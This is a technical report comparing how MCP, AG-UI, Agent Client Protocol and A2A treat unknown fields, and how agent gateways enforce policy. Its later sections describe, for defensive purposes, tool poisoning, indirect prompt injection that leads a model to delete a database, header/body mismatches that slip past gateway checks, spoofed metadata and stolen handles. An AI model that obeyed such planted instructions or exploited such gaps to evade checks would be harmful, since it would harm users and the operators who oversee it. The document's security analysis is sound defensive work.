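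Consumers must also remove unrecognised material from their input for a run before sending it. Producers must not invent event types and rely on consumers to ignore them. For private signals, they can use `CUSTOM` and `RAW`, two event types that the schema defines. Consumers recognise both types, so enforcement does not drop them, whatever private content they contain.

AG-UI's own software does not yet follow all of this. The Python and .NET SDKs keep unknown properties when they parse an event, which is correct for a parser, but they never strip them afterward, so application code can receive unknown material that the draft forbids. The reference implementation is stricter than the draft in one place. If it finds an unfamiliar value in a field with a fixed list of options, such as the role of a message's sender, it fails the run instead of stripping the value. The .NET SDK also rejects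 unknown roles. AG-UI describes these as gaps in the software and is keeping the rule as it is.

### Keeping unknown values

The proposal for version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, which would leave version 1 unchanged, approaches the same problem differently. A developer with the username benbrandt wrote it, and its revision history lists only the initial draft, dated 27 May 2026.

In version 1, most fields with a fixed list of text values are closed, including the status of a tool call, the reason an agent stopped and the kinds of permission a user can grant. An SDK generated from the schema can reject a whole message because it contains a status added in a newer version. benbrandt considers such rejection useful when the value determines whether a request can be carried out correctly, but needlessly disruptive when the value is only for display.

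The proposal would therefore open a field to unknown values where the receiver has a safe fallback. An editor that does not recognise a tool's status can show a generic label. It should preserve the original value when it stores, replays or forwards the data, so that a newer program can use it later. SDKs should pass the unknown value to application code in a special variant rather than silently discard it.

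Fields stay closed where no safe fallback exists. If an agent asks for permission to delete a file and receives an outcome it does not recognise, it can't safely guess whether the user agreed. The proposal allows the software to treat this as an error. It applies the same reasoning to values that select a transport or indicate how the user responded to a form. Even in an open field, a known variant with invalid contents must cause an error. AG-UI draws the same distinction between new and malformed material.

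An open list creates a risk of name collisions. A company might invent a status called `paused`, and the protocol's maintainers might later add `paused` with a different meaning. To prevent this, the proposal reserves values that begin with `_`, such as `_acme_paused`, for implementers. It reserves all other values, including ones not yet defined, for the protocol. Version 1 already uses the underscore for custom methods.

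An underscore in an unknown value's name means that the value comes from a particular product. A value without one should come from a newer version of the protocol, and the receiver must not treat it as a private extension. In either case, the receiver can't tell from the name what the value does.

Capability negotiation could prevent some of these surprises, since a sender could check whether the receiver supports a value before using it. benbrandt keeps negotiation for cases where the receiver has to act on a value, but argues that it doesn't solve parsing and storage. A program that only saves a conversation still has to be able to read it. Converting data back to version 1 isn't always possible either, and if an unknown version 2 value has no equivalent there, the conversion should fail instead of losing the value.

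### A2A's answer depends on the data format

Under A2A, implementations "SHOULD ignore unrecognized fields in messages" so that the protocol can evolve. This is weaker than a must-ignore rule because it is only a recommendation. It also does not specify whether the receiver should keep or discard the fields it ignores.

A2A formally defines its messages in Protocol Buffers, a language for describing data structures that gRPC also uses. In the binary encoding, which A2A uses over gRPC, old software keeps a field it does not recognise and includes it when it writes the message out again. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* warns that converting the message to JSON, the other main encoding, loses the field.

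Protocol Buffers' JSON encoding does not support unknown fields. According to *ProtoJSON Format*, old software that receives a new field will fail to parse the message unless its developer has set an option to ignore unknown fields. The commit message that accompanied this option's addition to the Go library, *encoding/jsonpb* (2019), quotes the guidance that a parser should reject unknown fields by default and may offer a way to ignore them.

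By default, a program that reads A2A's JSON with a standard Protocol Buffers library rejects messages that contain unknown fields, although A2A recommends accepting them. If the developer sets the library to ignore unknown fields, the program accepts the message but loses the new field. The same program would keep the field over gRPC, yet A2A requires an agent that supports several formats to behave consistently in all of them.

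AG-UI requires a consumer to make the same decision to accept or reject an event whether it arrives as JSON or in binary form. Otherwise, the producer's choice of format would determine whether a run fails. AG-UI makes exceptions for what the binary format can't express. For example, if a producer leaves out a required piece of text, the JSON version fails because the field is missing, while the binary version passes because the text arrives as empty.

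A2A is less tolerant of unknown enum values than of unknown fields. In one example in the specification, a client requests all tasks in the state `TASK_STATE_RUNNING`, which does not exist, and the agent rejects the request and lists the valid states. This helps if the client's developer made a mistake, but an old agent would presumably also reject a newly added state sent by a newer client. The encoding also makes it harder to add values. Under Protocol Buffers' rules for JSON, adding an enum value is safe only if all the relevant clients send enums as numbers, but A2A requires names.

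Version 1.0 of A2A also made one kind of unknown content harder to detect. Each part of a message must contain exactly one of four fields (`text`, `raw`, `url` or `data`), and the field's name now identifies the kind of part. If a later version adds a fifth field, the part will appear empty to an older agent that ignores that field. According to the Protocol Buffers documentation, when no known field in such a group is set, software can't tell whether the sender left the group empty or used a field from another version. In version 0.3, the part would have had a label that the agent could report as unknown. AG-UI would remove such a part and warn about it, but A2A's rule on unrecognised fields does not cover this case.

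In A2A, an agent that receives a media type it does not support, such as an unsupported image type, returns an error specific to that problem. The security advice is to reject unexpected types.

### Whether to remove or keep unknown data

AG-UI and the Agent Client Protocol proposal differ partly because their rules apply at different stages. AG-UI's rule protects application code at the last step before that code receives an event. The proposal also covers data that a program stores or passes on, where the case for keeping unknown values is strong. If an old editor saves a conversation with an unfamiliar tool status, an upgraded editor can display that status later. If the old editor had stripped the status before saving, the upgraded one could not recover it. For a similar reason, AG-UI's parsers keep unknown properties so that middleware can use them.

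The two rules conflict, however, at the boundary with application code. AG-UI forbids a consumer to deliver unknown material to the application, while the proposal tells SDKs to make it available. AG-UI's rule is safer for an application that copies whole messages into a language model's context, because the model can't act on a field that the application never received. Under the proposal, that protection depends on each application's developer noticing the special variant and deciding what to do with it. AG-UI's advantage is smaller in practice while two of its SDKs lack the stage that strips unknown material.

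The protocols are more alike in what they reject. MCP rejects an unknown `resultType`, A2A enforces required extensions, and the Agent Client Protocol proposal allows the set of permission outcomes to stay closed. In each case, a receiver that continued would have to guess what the sender meant.

AG-UI is a partial exception. It fails a run over a malformed value but not over an unfamiliar one, even if the unfamiliar value is the outcome of an operation. If that outcome is in an optional field, the consumer removes it, logs a warning, and delivers the rest of the event. The application can't tell from the event itself that it ever had an outcome.

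The table compares the rules. "v1" is the current version of the Agent Client Protocol, "v2" is the May 2026 proposal, and a dash means the rules discussed here do not cover the case.

| Unknown item | MCP (July 2026) | AG-UI (draft) | Agent Client Protocol | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Return an error | — | v1: ignore notifications, but not requests | Return an error |
| Result type | Treat the result as invalid | Strip an unknown outcome and continue | v2: may fail if the value controls a request | — |
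| Event or notification | No rule in the *Overview*, but never reply | Drop it and warn | v1: ignore it; v2: may keep it for replay or display | — |
| Field | Base schema allows it, with no rule for the receiver | Strip it and warn, except in open objects | v2: keep the contents of unknown variants in open fields | Should ignore it |
| Enum value | No general rule | Strip it, though current software may fail | v2: keep it if there is a safe fallback; otherwise may fail | Rejected in the specification's example |
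| Extension | The party that supports it uses the core protocol or rejects the request | Private signals use `CUSTOM` or `RAW` events | v1: underscore for custom methods; v2: also for custom values | Ignore it, or return an error if the agent requires it |
| Version | Return an error that lists supported versions | — | v2: conversion to v1 fails if it would lose an unknown value | Return an error; no header means 0.3 |

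## What do agent gateways do with messages they do not recognise?

Most of these rules apply to the client or server that acts on a message, and the protocols give gateway developers much less guidance. The clearest rule for intermediaries in Model Context Protocol covers `Mcp-Param-` headers, which carry copies of the tool parameters that a server has marked. An intermediary must forward any of these headers that it doesn't recognise.

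MCP takes this rule from HTTP. Section 5.1 of the current HTTP standard, RFC 9110 (reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*), requires a proxy to forward header fields it does not recognise, with two exceptions. A proxy doesn't forward a field that the sender has listed in the `Connection` header, which marks fields meant only for the next machine on the route. A proxy may also block or change unrecognised fields if someone has specifically configured it to. This is meant to let HTTP gain new features without anyone updating or removing the proxies already in use.

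HTTP's exception for configured proxies allows default-deny if an operator chooses it deliberately. MCP's version of the rule doesn't repeat the exception, though it arguably includes it by citing the HTTP standard. Whether it does makes little practical difference, because an MCP server will often reject a request whose headers a gateway has removed.

### Why removing a header breaks a working client

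Suppose a gateway removes every header its operator has not approved, and a client calls a database tool whose `region` parameter the server has marked for copying into a header. As MCP requires, the client sends the region in both the body and a header. The gateway deletes the header, so the server finds a region in the body with no matching header and must reject the call with a `HeaderMismatch` error. The client should then fetch the list of tools again, in case the server has changed its markings, and retry with the right headers. But the markings have not changed, so the client sends the same header and the gateway deletes it again.

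The error also misleads developers about which program is at fault. The Model Context Protocol specification attributes a value in the body with no matching header to a "non-conforming client", so a developer who follows the specification will first look for a bug in the client, even though the client has none.

Some deletions cause no error. Every request should carry the header `MCP-Protocol-Version`. If a gateway deletes it, a server that still supports the oldest clients may treat the request as using the March 2025 protocol version, even though the body still specifies July 2026.

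A fixed list of header names can't prevent these failures, because each server's developer chooses the part after `Mcp-Param-`. The practical solution is to approve the whole prefix. The gateway then forwards headers that nobody has reviewed, but only those with that prefix. Their values must be integers, booleans or strings, though a string can contain any text.

MCP recommends refusal in one situation. When a gateway uses the copied headers to enforce a policy, such as a rate limit for each customer, it should check that the request's protocol version requires servers to compare those headers with the body. If the version is older or missing, the gateway should reject the request, since the server may never check the headers. The comparison is new in July 2026, so a gateway that follows this advice rejects requests from every client on an older version.

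MCP requires an intermediary that finds a fault in these headers to return an HTTP error, but does not require it to include a JSON-RPC error in the body. Without the JSON-RPC error, a client may mistake the server for an old one and switch to the older protocol. In MCP's TypeScript SDK, a timeout over HTTP causes a connection error rather than this switch, so a gateway that silently drops the client's first request at least causes a visible failure.

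### Four settings that "default-deny" can mean

Beyond these header rules, gateway behaviour depends on the product and its settings. "Default-deny" can describe at least four of those settings:

- **Unknown method:** the request names an operation for which the gateway has no rule, such as `tasks/update`.
- **Unknown tool:** the method is the familiar `tools/call`, but nobody has approved the tool.
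- **Unknown field:** the gateway accepts the method and the tool, but the message also contains something new, such as `inputResponses` or an A2A extension.
- **Failed check:** the gateway tries to apply a rule and can't, perhaps because the rule causes an error or because an outside service does not respond.

A gateway can be strict on one of these and open on another, so an operator who knows only that a product "denies by default" can't tell where it is strict. The term "forward compatibility" is no clearer. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification*, for the gateway used in its automated workflows, lists it as a design goal and explains it as "graceful rejection of unknown configuration features". This is close to the opposite of the usual meaning, although it concerns the gateway's configuration file, not the messages that pass through it.

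### Unknown methods

Traefik's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes an add-on that turns the company's web proxy into an MCP gateway. Operators write policies that allow or deny a request according to its method, its parameters and the user's access token. If no policy matches, the gateway denies the request unless the operator has changed this default.

The gateway always allows three methods, and operators can't deny them. One is `server/discover`, which a client uses to ask what a server supports. The other two are the messages a client sends to complete the older handshake. This exception is sensible because an older client can't use the server at all without completing the handshake.

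This list does not include `subscriptions/listen`, which July 2026 clients use to learn that a server's tools have changed. A gateway with the default setting refuses it until the operator adds a policy, and Traefik provides the few lines required. The policies apply to POST requests, so the GET stream that older clients used apparently needed no such permission. Upgrading a client and changing nothing else could therefore stop it from receiving notices of tool changes.

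Refusing one optional request may also disrupt the client's whole session. The gateway returns the HTTP status 403, "Forbidden", with a JSON-RPC error in the body, and most MCP clients report this as a broken session. According to Traefik, VS Code recovers by itself, but in Claude Desktop the session stays broken until the user restarts the program. Operators can make the gateway return the same error with status 200, which normally means success. The July revision removed sessions from MCP, so clients written for that revision may handle refusals better.

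A provisional Kubernetes proposal by Kube Agentic Networking starts from a similar list. By default, an agent may call `tools/list` and the two handshake methods, but it may call a tool only after someone has allowed it. The list omits `server/discover`, which replaced part of the handshake in July. Even a short list of harmless methods needs maintenance, because an omission can keep a new client from learning what a server supports.

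Rules about tools don't necessarily cover new methods. Pomerium, an access proxy described in iximiuz Labs' tutorial *Securing MCP Servers and MCP Apps with Pomerium*, has rules that match tool names, but they apply only to `tools/call`. If an operator denies a tool by name, the rule blocks new calls to it but doesn't affect `tasks/update`, which carries further input to a task that is already running.

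### Unknown tools

When a server adds a tool, the gateway controls separately whether the tool appears in the server's list and whether agents can call it. By default, Traefik's gateway shows every tool but denies calls that no policy allows. Its documentation recommends showing more when in doubt, because calls are still checked separately.

That advice makes sense for access control, but it doesn't account for the language model, which normally receives each listed tool's description from the client. An unapproved tool's description can therefore influence an agent that isn't allowed to call the tool. The open-source gateway agentgateway avoids this by listing only the tools the user is allowed to call.

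Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification by the company's Agent Governance Toolkit team, allows every tool by default, although one of its principles is that unknown agents start with no access to tools. The gateway's list of allowed tools starts empty, and an empty list means that every tool is allowed. Once an operator adds a tool to the list, the gateway blocks every tool not on it.

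The same reversal occurs in agentgateway's *HTTP authorization*, which describes three kinds of rule. The gateway blocks a request that matches any "deny" rule or fails to match any "require" rule. Otherwise, it lets the request through if it matches an "allow" rule or if there are no allow rules. Adding the first allow rule therefore blocks every request that doesn't match it, and deleting the last one removes that restriction. Under Microsoft's draft, an operator who empties the list of allowed tools to shut them all off would instead permit them all.

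GitHub's draft also allows every tool by default. The integration company MuleSoft lets operators of its Omni Gateway choose between two quite different approaches, which its *MCP Schema Validation Policy* explains. With the Validate Tool Schema option, the gateway answers requests for the tool list from its own trusted copy without contacting the server. Agents then cannot see a new tool until somebody updates the copy.

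With that option off, the gateway can compare the server's list with the trusted copy. One check finds tools missing from the copy and flags any whose name is within two single-character edits of a trusted tool's name. Another detects changes to the descriptions or schemas of known tools. The operator decides whether the gateway logs a problem, removes the tool or blocks the whole list. These checks are off by default. When they are on, the gateway examines only the first 200 tools in a response unless the operator changes the limit, and it lets the rest through with a note in the log.

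### Unknown fields and extensions

Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes the most explicit setting for unknown content, as part of its gateway controls for traffic that uses A2A or AP2, the payments protocol built on A2A. If a message contains an extension that no rule names, the gateway passes the extension by default, but it can be set to strip the extension or reject the message. Operators can set different rules for requests and responses, and can require, allow, strip or reject individual extensions by identifier.

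A separate control requires certain extensions to be present. If a request lacks one, the gateway rejects it before running any policy or payment check. An operator could therefore require every request to include a known identity extension whose contents match a schema, and still accept any number of unknown extensions.

Stripping is safer for A2A extensions than for MCP headers. If the gateway removes a client's request for an optional extension, the client can tell from the agent's list of activated extensions that the extension is not active. But if the agent requires the extension, it returns an error that makes the client appear to be at fault, much as an MCP server does when a header is missing.

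Microsoft's draft requires tool servers to strip any argument that the tool's schema does not mention, and to log the removal. This protects the tool from unexpected input, but if the schema is outdated, the server could strip the argument that marks a payment as simulated, and the tool would then make a real payment. The log would explain the error only after the payment had been made.

MuleSoft's Validate Tool Schema option also checks arguments. It rejects an unfamiliar argument only if the tool's developer wrote the schema to forbid additional fields, because JSON Schema, the format for these descriptions, permits them by default.

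A policy that denies unlisted methods and tools by default can still let through fields it doesn't recognise. An example policy from Traefik allows a request if the method is `tools/call`, the tool is `get_weather` and the user belongs to a particular group. A repeated call that also contains `inputResponses` meets all three conditions, so the gateway lets it through without checking the new field. Policies can read any part of the request, so an operator who knows about the field can write a rule against it. But none of the ten functions in the policy language tests whether a request contains fields outside a given set, so operators have to list the fields they want to exclude.

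The policies also evaluate only requests from the client, not messages from the server. Since July 2026, a server's requests for user input or model output have arrived inside results.

### When the check itself fails

Microsoft's draft is strictest about errors, requiring every component to deny when something goes wrong. The gateway blocks a tool call that needs a person's approval if the approval is still pending or if nobody has set up a way to approve calls. It also rejects arguments larger than one megabyte, whereas MuleSoft's gateway lets tools beyond its limit through without examining them.

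The draft lists 14 operations and what should happen when each one fails. Twelve of the responses are strict, such as denying a call or treating a scanned tool as unsafe. The other two are lenient. If the gateway can't reach the database of known software vulnerabilities, it logs an error and returns an empty list, which looks the same as a clean result. If the comparison between a server's current tools and a stored baseline fails, the gateway adopts the current tools as the new baseline and reports no change. An altered tool would then become part of the baseline for later comparisons.

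agentgateway treats a rule it cannot evaluate as false, so a require rule then blocks the request, but a deny rule does not. In agentgateway's example, an operator wants every request to carry an access token for a service called `my-service`. The operator could require the token to name that service, or deny any token that names a different one. The two rules have the same effect when the token names a service. If the token is missing, the gateway can evaluate neither rule, so the require rule blocks the request and the deny rule lets it continue. The documentation recommends require rules for this reason.

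A protocol upgrade could expose the same weakness. Suppose an operator has a rule that denies requests based on the value of a field, and a new version of the protocol moves that field. If the gateway can't evaluate the rule without it, the gateway stops denying those requests, even though nobody has changed its configuration. A require rule on the same field would block all the new traffic, which would break the upgrade but make the operator aware of the problem.

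agentgateway has a stricter default for guardrails, which are outside services that approve or change requests. If the service is unreachable or returns an error, the gateway denies the request. Operators who care more about availability can reverse this setting.

The table summarises the documented behaviour. A dash means that the behaviour discussed here does not include that case.

| Product or draft | Unknown method | Unknown tool | Unknown field or extension | Failed check |
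|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traefik | Denies by default, with three exceptions | Shows it in lists but denies calls by default | Passes if the request matches an allow policy | — |
| agentgateway | Allows it unless the operator has written allow rules | Hides it from lists if the user may not call it | — | A failed deny rule does not block; a failed require rule does |
| Microsoft (draft) | — | Allows it if the list of allowed tools is empty | Strips unknown arguments and logs the removal | Denies, with two lenient exceptions |
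| Affinidi | — | — | Passes A2A extensions by default; can strip or reject | — |
| MuleSoft | Rejects methods it does not recognise | Passes by default; optional checks | Can check arguments against the tool's schema | Blocks the tool list if checks are on but there is no trusted copy |

### MuleSoft's rejection of valid methods

MuleSoft's gateway also provides the clearest documented case of a strict rule blocking legitimate messages. According to its release notes, MuleSoft added its first MCP policies on 28 May 2025, in version 1.9.3 of what was then called Flex Gateway. One of them, MCP Schema Validation, returns an error for any request that does not comply with the MCP specification.

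MuleSoft's *MCP Schema Validation* (2026) announced on 2 September 2026 that version 1.3.0 of the policy "no longer rejects valid MCP methods" from the revisions of 18 June and 25 November 2025. It lists nine methods. Three are requests from a server to a client: `roots/list` for the folders the server may use, `sampling/createMessage` for text from the client's model, and `elicitation/create` for information from the user. The other six are notifications from the server. It sends `notifications/message` to pass on log entries, `notifications/resources/updated` when a resource changes, and `notifications/elicitation/complete` when a user has finished with an elicitation web page. It sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`, `notifications/prompts/list_changed` and `notifications/resources/list_changed` when the lists of tools, prompts and resources change.

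The fix came 441 days after the June 2025 revision, which added `elicitation/create`, and 281 days after the November 2025 revision, which added `notifications/elicitation/complete`. The other seven methods were already in MCP's first version, from November 2024. If the policy rejected those seven from the policy's own first release, it did so for 462 days. The note doesn't say when the blocking began, so all three figures are upper limits on how long it lasted.

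A slow response to new versions therefore explains only part of the problem. All nine methods are used in messages that servers send to clients, so a more likely explanation is that the policy's developers started from a list of the methods that clients send. The practical effect is hard to judge because, in the 2025 versions, these messages usually reached clients inside HTTP responses, while the current documentation describes a policy that checks incoming requests and lets most responses through. MuleSoft did not explain when the policy encountered the nine methods or how many customers had trouble with them.

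An earlier edition of MuleSoft's *MCP Schema Validation Policy* states that the policy had no configuration parameters. The current version has several, but none adds a method to the accepted list. Customers who had trouble could therefore either wait or switch off the whole policy, losing its protection against malformed requests. MuleSoft released three other versions of the policy between April and August 2026, and the August one introduced the checks for suspicious tools.

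MCP had changed again five weeks before the fix arrived. Under this revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), `elicitation/create`, `sampling/createMessage` and `roots/list` no longer travel as separate requests. The fix still helps with older clients and servers. But MuleSoft's documentation lists the June 2025 version as the newest that the policy supports, and neither the documentation nor the September note mentions `server/discover` or `subscriptions/listen`. Operators would have to test whether the policy accepts them.

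MuleSoft has handled the version change more openly for A2A. It lists one schema-validation policy for version 1.0 and another for earlier traffic, along with a "transcoder" that converts version 1.0 messages to version 0.3. A transcoder lets an old agent keep working behind the gateway, but it can't convert features that have no equivalent in the old version.

### How much legitimate traffic do gateways block?

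We found no published measurements of how much legitimate agent traffic gateways block or how long they typically take to support a new protocol version. Browser developers collected such figures when network devices interfered with new versions of TLS, the web's encryption protocol. For agent gateways, the evidence consists of product documentation and a few dated release notes.

Boomi (2026), another vendor of software for connecting business systems, had a comparable delay. It added support for elicitation through a web page on 13 August 2026, 261 days after Model Context Protocol (2025) published the revision that introduced it. The same release fixed a fault that had stopped an MCP server from connecting when a customer upgraded the MCP client. Boomi didn't state whether its product had blocked this kind of elicitation before August or had not offered it, so the delay is not evidence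 of wrongful blocking.

Two vendors are too small a sample to estimate the usual delay. Measuring the delay from the date of a revision also overstates the disruption, because clients and servers take time to adopt new features, and rejecting a method does no harm until someone uses it.

Release notes are also a biased record. A customer whose tool stops working has a reason to complain, and the vendor can then announce a fix. If a gateway lets a new field through unchecked, everything appears to work and nobody files a report. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on this difference when they argued that people soon notice wrongful refusals. The MuleSoft case only partly supports them, because someone did notice that the policy was rejecting valid messages, but possibly more than a year after the rejections began.

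## How can protocol extensions carry content past a check?

Few customers complain when a gateway lets too much through, so most evidence of this failure comes from security researchers, who read specifications, test software and scan servers on the internet. They describe three weaknesses. A message may contain the same fact twice, so that the gateway checks one copy while the server acts on the other. A message may also include a container whose contents the protocol does not define. Finally, a gateway may inspect a whole message and still miss harmful text, because the harm depends on how a language model or browser will interpret it.

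Much of what researchers have published about the July 2026 revision of MCP is prediction. The fullest set of predictions is in *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis of the release candidate by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the web security company Akamai. SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) covered the analysis on 25 June, about a month before the final version of the specification came out. Zavodchik and colleagues expected the revision to reduce or remove three risks: stolen session IDs, unexpected requests from servers, and weak login methods. They also expected five new ones: tampering with the state that a client carries between calls, false metadata, conflicts and leaks in the new headers, malicious interface pages, and long-running tasks that exhaust a server. They worked from the specification and report no software tests.

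### Two copies of the same fact

MCP clients now copy the method, the tool name and some parameters into HTTP headers. A gateway might therefore allow a call whose header names a harmless tool, while the server runs a different tool named in the body. Zavodchik and colleagues predicted that attackers would use such conflicts to get around security controls or hide from monitoring. The problem resembles HTTP request smuggling, an older weakness in which two web servers disagree about where a request ends.

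SEP-2243, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers, warns that a dishonest client could send a request to a less secure region, avoid a rate limit by naming another customer, or misrepresent the operation to a security policy. To prevent this, servers and any intermediaries that process the body must reject a request in which the two copies differ. A proxy that only forwards the body does not have to check anything.

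Under Model Context Protocol's transport rules, header names are case-insensitive but their values are case-sensitive. Servers should compare whole numbers as numbers, so that 42 equals 42.0. A gateway that compares them as text would reject a valid request.

A gateway can check the method and the tool name without the tool's schema. To check a custom header such as `Mcp-Param-Region`, it needs the current schema, because only the schema identifies the parameter that the header copies. A gateway with an outdated schema could compare the header with the wrong value or find no value to compare.

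### Can a proxy enforce policy from headers alone?

A week before the revision came out, Posta argued on agentgateway's blog that the new headers work for routing but not for security (*MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*). A proxy that reads only the headers can't detect a mismatch between them and the body. Posta called such a proxy "not just insufficient but actively unsafe".

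Posta also ran a small test with agentgateway in front of a reference MCP server. The gateway forwarded a call whose header and body matched and rejected two requests in which they didn't, which shows that a gateway can make the comparison. The test did not include a header-only proxy or show whether the server would have rejected the same requests by itself. Posta was also promoting a product that competes with simpler proxies.

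A header-only proxy technically complies with SEP-2243, because the duty to compare covers only software that processes the body. The proxy can't do the comparison, so it depends entirely on the server. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, considers that acceptable under one condition. The guide, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, uses the example of limiting each customer to ten calls per minute to a database tool. Before July, enforcing such a rule meant parsing every body, and Körbächer reports that most operators never wrote one. Now a proxy can enforce it by using two headers to count calls.

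This holds only if the gateway follows SEP-2243's advice to reject requests on older protocol versions, because servers on those versions need not compare the copies. Körbächer suggests that operators could instead send older requests to a separate path that inspects the body. This would let them keep serving older clients, but they would still have to run a body parser.

The client also writes the version header. A server that follows the July revision must compare it with the version number in the body's `_meta` and reject the request if the two differ. The safety of a proxy that reads only headers therefore depends on whether the servers behind it enforce this rule.

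### Do implementations follow the rules?

In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) compared MCP's ten official SDKs with 275 rules from a mid-2025 version of the specification. A program extracted the relevant code from each SDK, then a language model judged whether that code implemented each rule and reported 1,270 omissions. Human experts reviewed 400 of the model's judgments, including 200 reported omissions, and confirmed 86% of those omissions.

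The study attributes the rules missing from SDKs to MCP's effort to suit many kinds of agent. By its count, only 59 of the 275 rules apply unconditionally, and developers tend to skip the rest. The study's own table only weakly supports this explanation, because the SDKs lacked, on average, a little under half of the unconditional rules and almost the same share of the others. If those figures are right, making a rule mandatory had little effect on whether developers implemented it. The header comparison is mandatory, but it came later, so the study can't show how many SDKs enforce it.

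Yang and colleagues also report 1,265 "potential risks". They used a language model to judge whether each of the 1,270 omissions was exploitable, and it ruled out only five. Passing a filter that removes so little is weak evidence that an omission is dangerous. The researchers also sent 26 reports to maintainers, who acknowledged 20 and gave five of those high priority. These responses are better evidence that the gaps exist. But most of the reports were public and deliberately left out any method of exploitation, so the maintainers were mostly confirming a failure to follow the specification.

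The study proposes making the most important optional rules mandatory and testing SDKs for compliance before each release. The tests would probably help more than new mandatory rules, since the SDKs had already failed to implement many of the existing ones. MCP's maintainers invited the researchers to contribute their tool to a planned set of conformance tests.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 52 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers tested in July 2026 accepted malformed protocol messages. A server that tolerates input the specification forbids is more likely to read a message differently from the gateway in front of it. The measurements ended four days before the July revision came out, so they do not cover the new headers.

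### Containers with undefined contents

MCP's `_meta` object can contain keys that the protocol does not define. Zavodchik and colleagues warned that a client could use such a key to claim that it belongs to an administrator or has already logged in. The protocol does not sign these keys, so a server that relied on them for access decisions could expose another customer's data. They recommend treating all client metadata as untrusted and verifying it cryptographically. They assume a carelessly written server but do not name one.

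A gateway can't delete `_meta`, because the object holds the protocol version and client capabilities that Model Context Protocol requires in every request. It also carries tracing identifiers, which operators use to follow one request through several services. A gateway that wants to block unknown metadata therefore has to filter `_meta` key by key.

Extension settings are another such container. Each extension defines the format of its own settings. For example, those for MCP Apps list the kinds of page that a client can display. In SEP-2133, the framework for MCP extensions, Alexander advises clients and servers to treat any new field or data from an extension as untrusted and to validate it comprehensively. This is sound advice, but it is only a recommendation and does not mention gateways. A gateway can follow it only once someone has written rules for the extension's fields. Even then,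 if the extension allows free text in a field, any text will pass.

AG-UI's draft forbids a more deliberate use of undefined content, in which developers send private signals between their own programs as events of an unknown type. This would otherwise be easy, because a consumer must survive such events and everyone else's software ignores them. According to the draft, unknown events survive so that the protocol can add new ones, not "so a producer can smuggle private signalling through the stream".

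A consumer can't directly enforce the ban on private events, because it can't tell them from events added in a newer version of the protocol. It drops both, so a producer gains little by breaking the rule. In AG-UI's binary format, an older reader can't recover the name of the unknown type, so its warning would show only that it had dropped something.

Developers who obey the ban use `CUSTOM` and `RAW` events instead, and a safety check that looks only at event types would let these through. The ban still helps, because anyone writing inspection rules for private content can start with these two types and doesn't have to anticipate every name a developer might invent. But the inspection rules would still have to examine what the events contain.

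### Valid messages that cause harm

A schema describes the form of a message. It may require a tool's description to be text, for instance, but it can't ensure that the text is honest. A sentence that explains what the tool does is valid, and so is one that tells the model to use the tool against the user's interests. The client's code stores and displays both as text, but the model reads both as part of its context and may act on either.

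Security researchers call malicious instructions in a tool's description or other metadata "tool poisoning", and usually call those in outside material the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email, "indirect prompt injection". A gateway may recognise the message type, find every field in its proper place and still forward either kind of attack.

Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues surveyed this problem in *Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025). They distinguish security failures, which involve unauthorised access or tampering, from safety failures, in which a system follows valid instructions to a harmful result. In MCP, a security failure can lead to a safety failure. For example, an attacker might plant a document in a company's knowledge base, and a model that reads it might mistakenly conclude that it has permission to delete a database.

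The survey argues that existing checks each lack part of the information needed to stop this. A traditional firewall can't judge a message's intent, and a model's safety filter can't see a tool call's later effects. The checks may also approve each step separately, because reading a document is harmless and the user may need the tool that deletes records. The danger comes from the sequence, in which text from a low-trust source leads to a powerful action.

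A valid message can be harmful even when no language model is involved. An MCP server can now issue an identifier, called a handle, in place of a session. A handle is harmful when anyone but its owner sends it, and a schema can't distinguish this from legitimate use. Zavodchik and colleagues predicted that attackers would guess handles if servers made them predictable. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, added that a prompt injection could reveal a handle, because handles now appear in the conversation that the model reads.

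Whether a stolen handle is useful depends on the server. Körbächer advises servers to check on every call that the handle belongs to the authenticated user, so that having the handle is not enough to gain access. If a server has no login, its handles should be impossible to guess and should expire. The identity check would stop a stranger, but it would not stop the user's own agent from misusing the handle because of a planted instruction.

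### Signed descriptions and shared caches

Gaire and colleagues recommend signed tool definitions to counter tool poisoning. They describe an existing proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which a provider signs a tool's description, schema and permissions. The host verifies the signature when it loads the tool and again when it calls it. Any change in what the tool does requires a new signature and fresh approval from the user.

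Signing tool descriptions is a good defence against a "rug pull", in which a server wins approval for a harmless tool and later changes it. It does much less against a tool that was malicious from the start, because a signature identifies the author of a description without showing that the description is safe. The survey therefore combines signing with narrow permissions for each tool, filters on outside content, and clear separators between that content and the user's instructions.

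Yang and colleagues examined a simpler protection against changed tools. MCP recommends that a server notify clients when its tool list changes, but the Python SDK did not send the notification automatically. The researchers argue that a malicious server could exploit this to change a description unnoticed, but such a server can withhold the notification whichever SDK it uses. Sending it automatically would mainly help honest servers keep their clients informed. A signature would let the client detect the change itself.

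The July revision lets a server mark its tool list as public, which allows shared caches to store it. Körbächer warns that a malicious description in such a cache would reach every client until the copy expires. A private tool list needs separate copies for different users. If a server wrongly marks a private list as public, it could expose one customer's tools to another. The guide recommends that operators treat this mislabeling as a security bug and check for it before deployment.

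### Interface pages

MCP Apps extends the problem from text that a model reads to pages that a browser engine runs. Zavodchik and colleagues predicted that attackers would use it for stored cross-site scripting, a long-standing type of attack on websites. An attacker saves harmful code through a tool that accepts user content, and the code runs when somebody else opens a page that displays that content.

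MCP requires the client to display these pages in a sandbox, an isolated frame that restricts what a page can reach. This should prevent a page from taking over the whole application. But a compromised page could still read the data displayed in its own panel and send it elsewhere. It could also show a fake password request, which the user might well trust because it appears inside a familiar AI product.

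The proposed defence is output encoding, which converts stored content so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. The developer who builds the page is in the best position to do this. A gateway receives the finished page, where it may be hard to tell the developer's code from code somebody else inserted.

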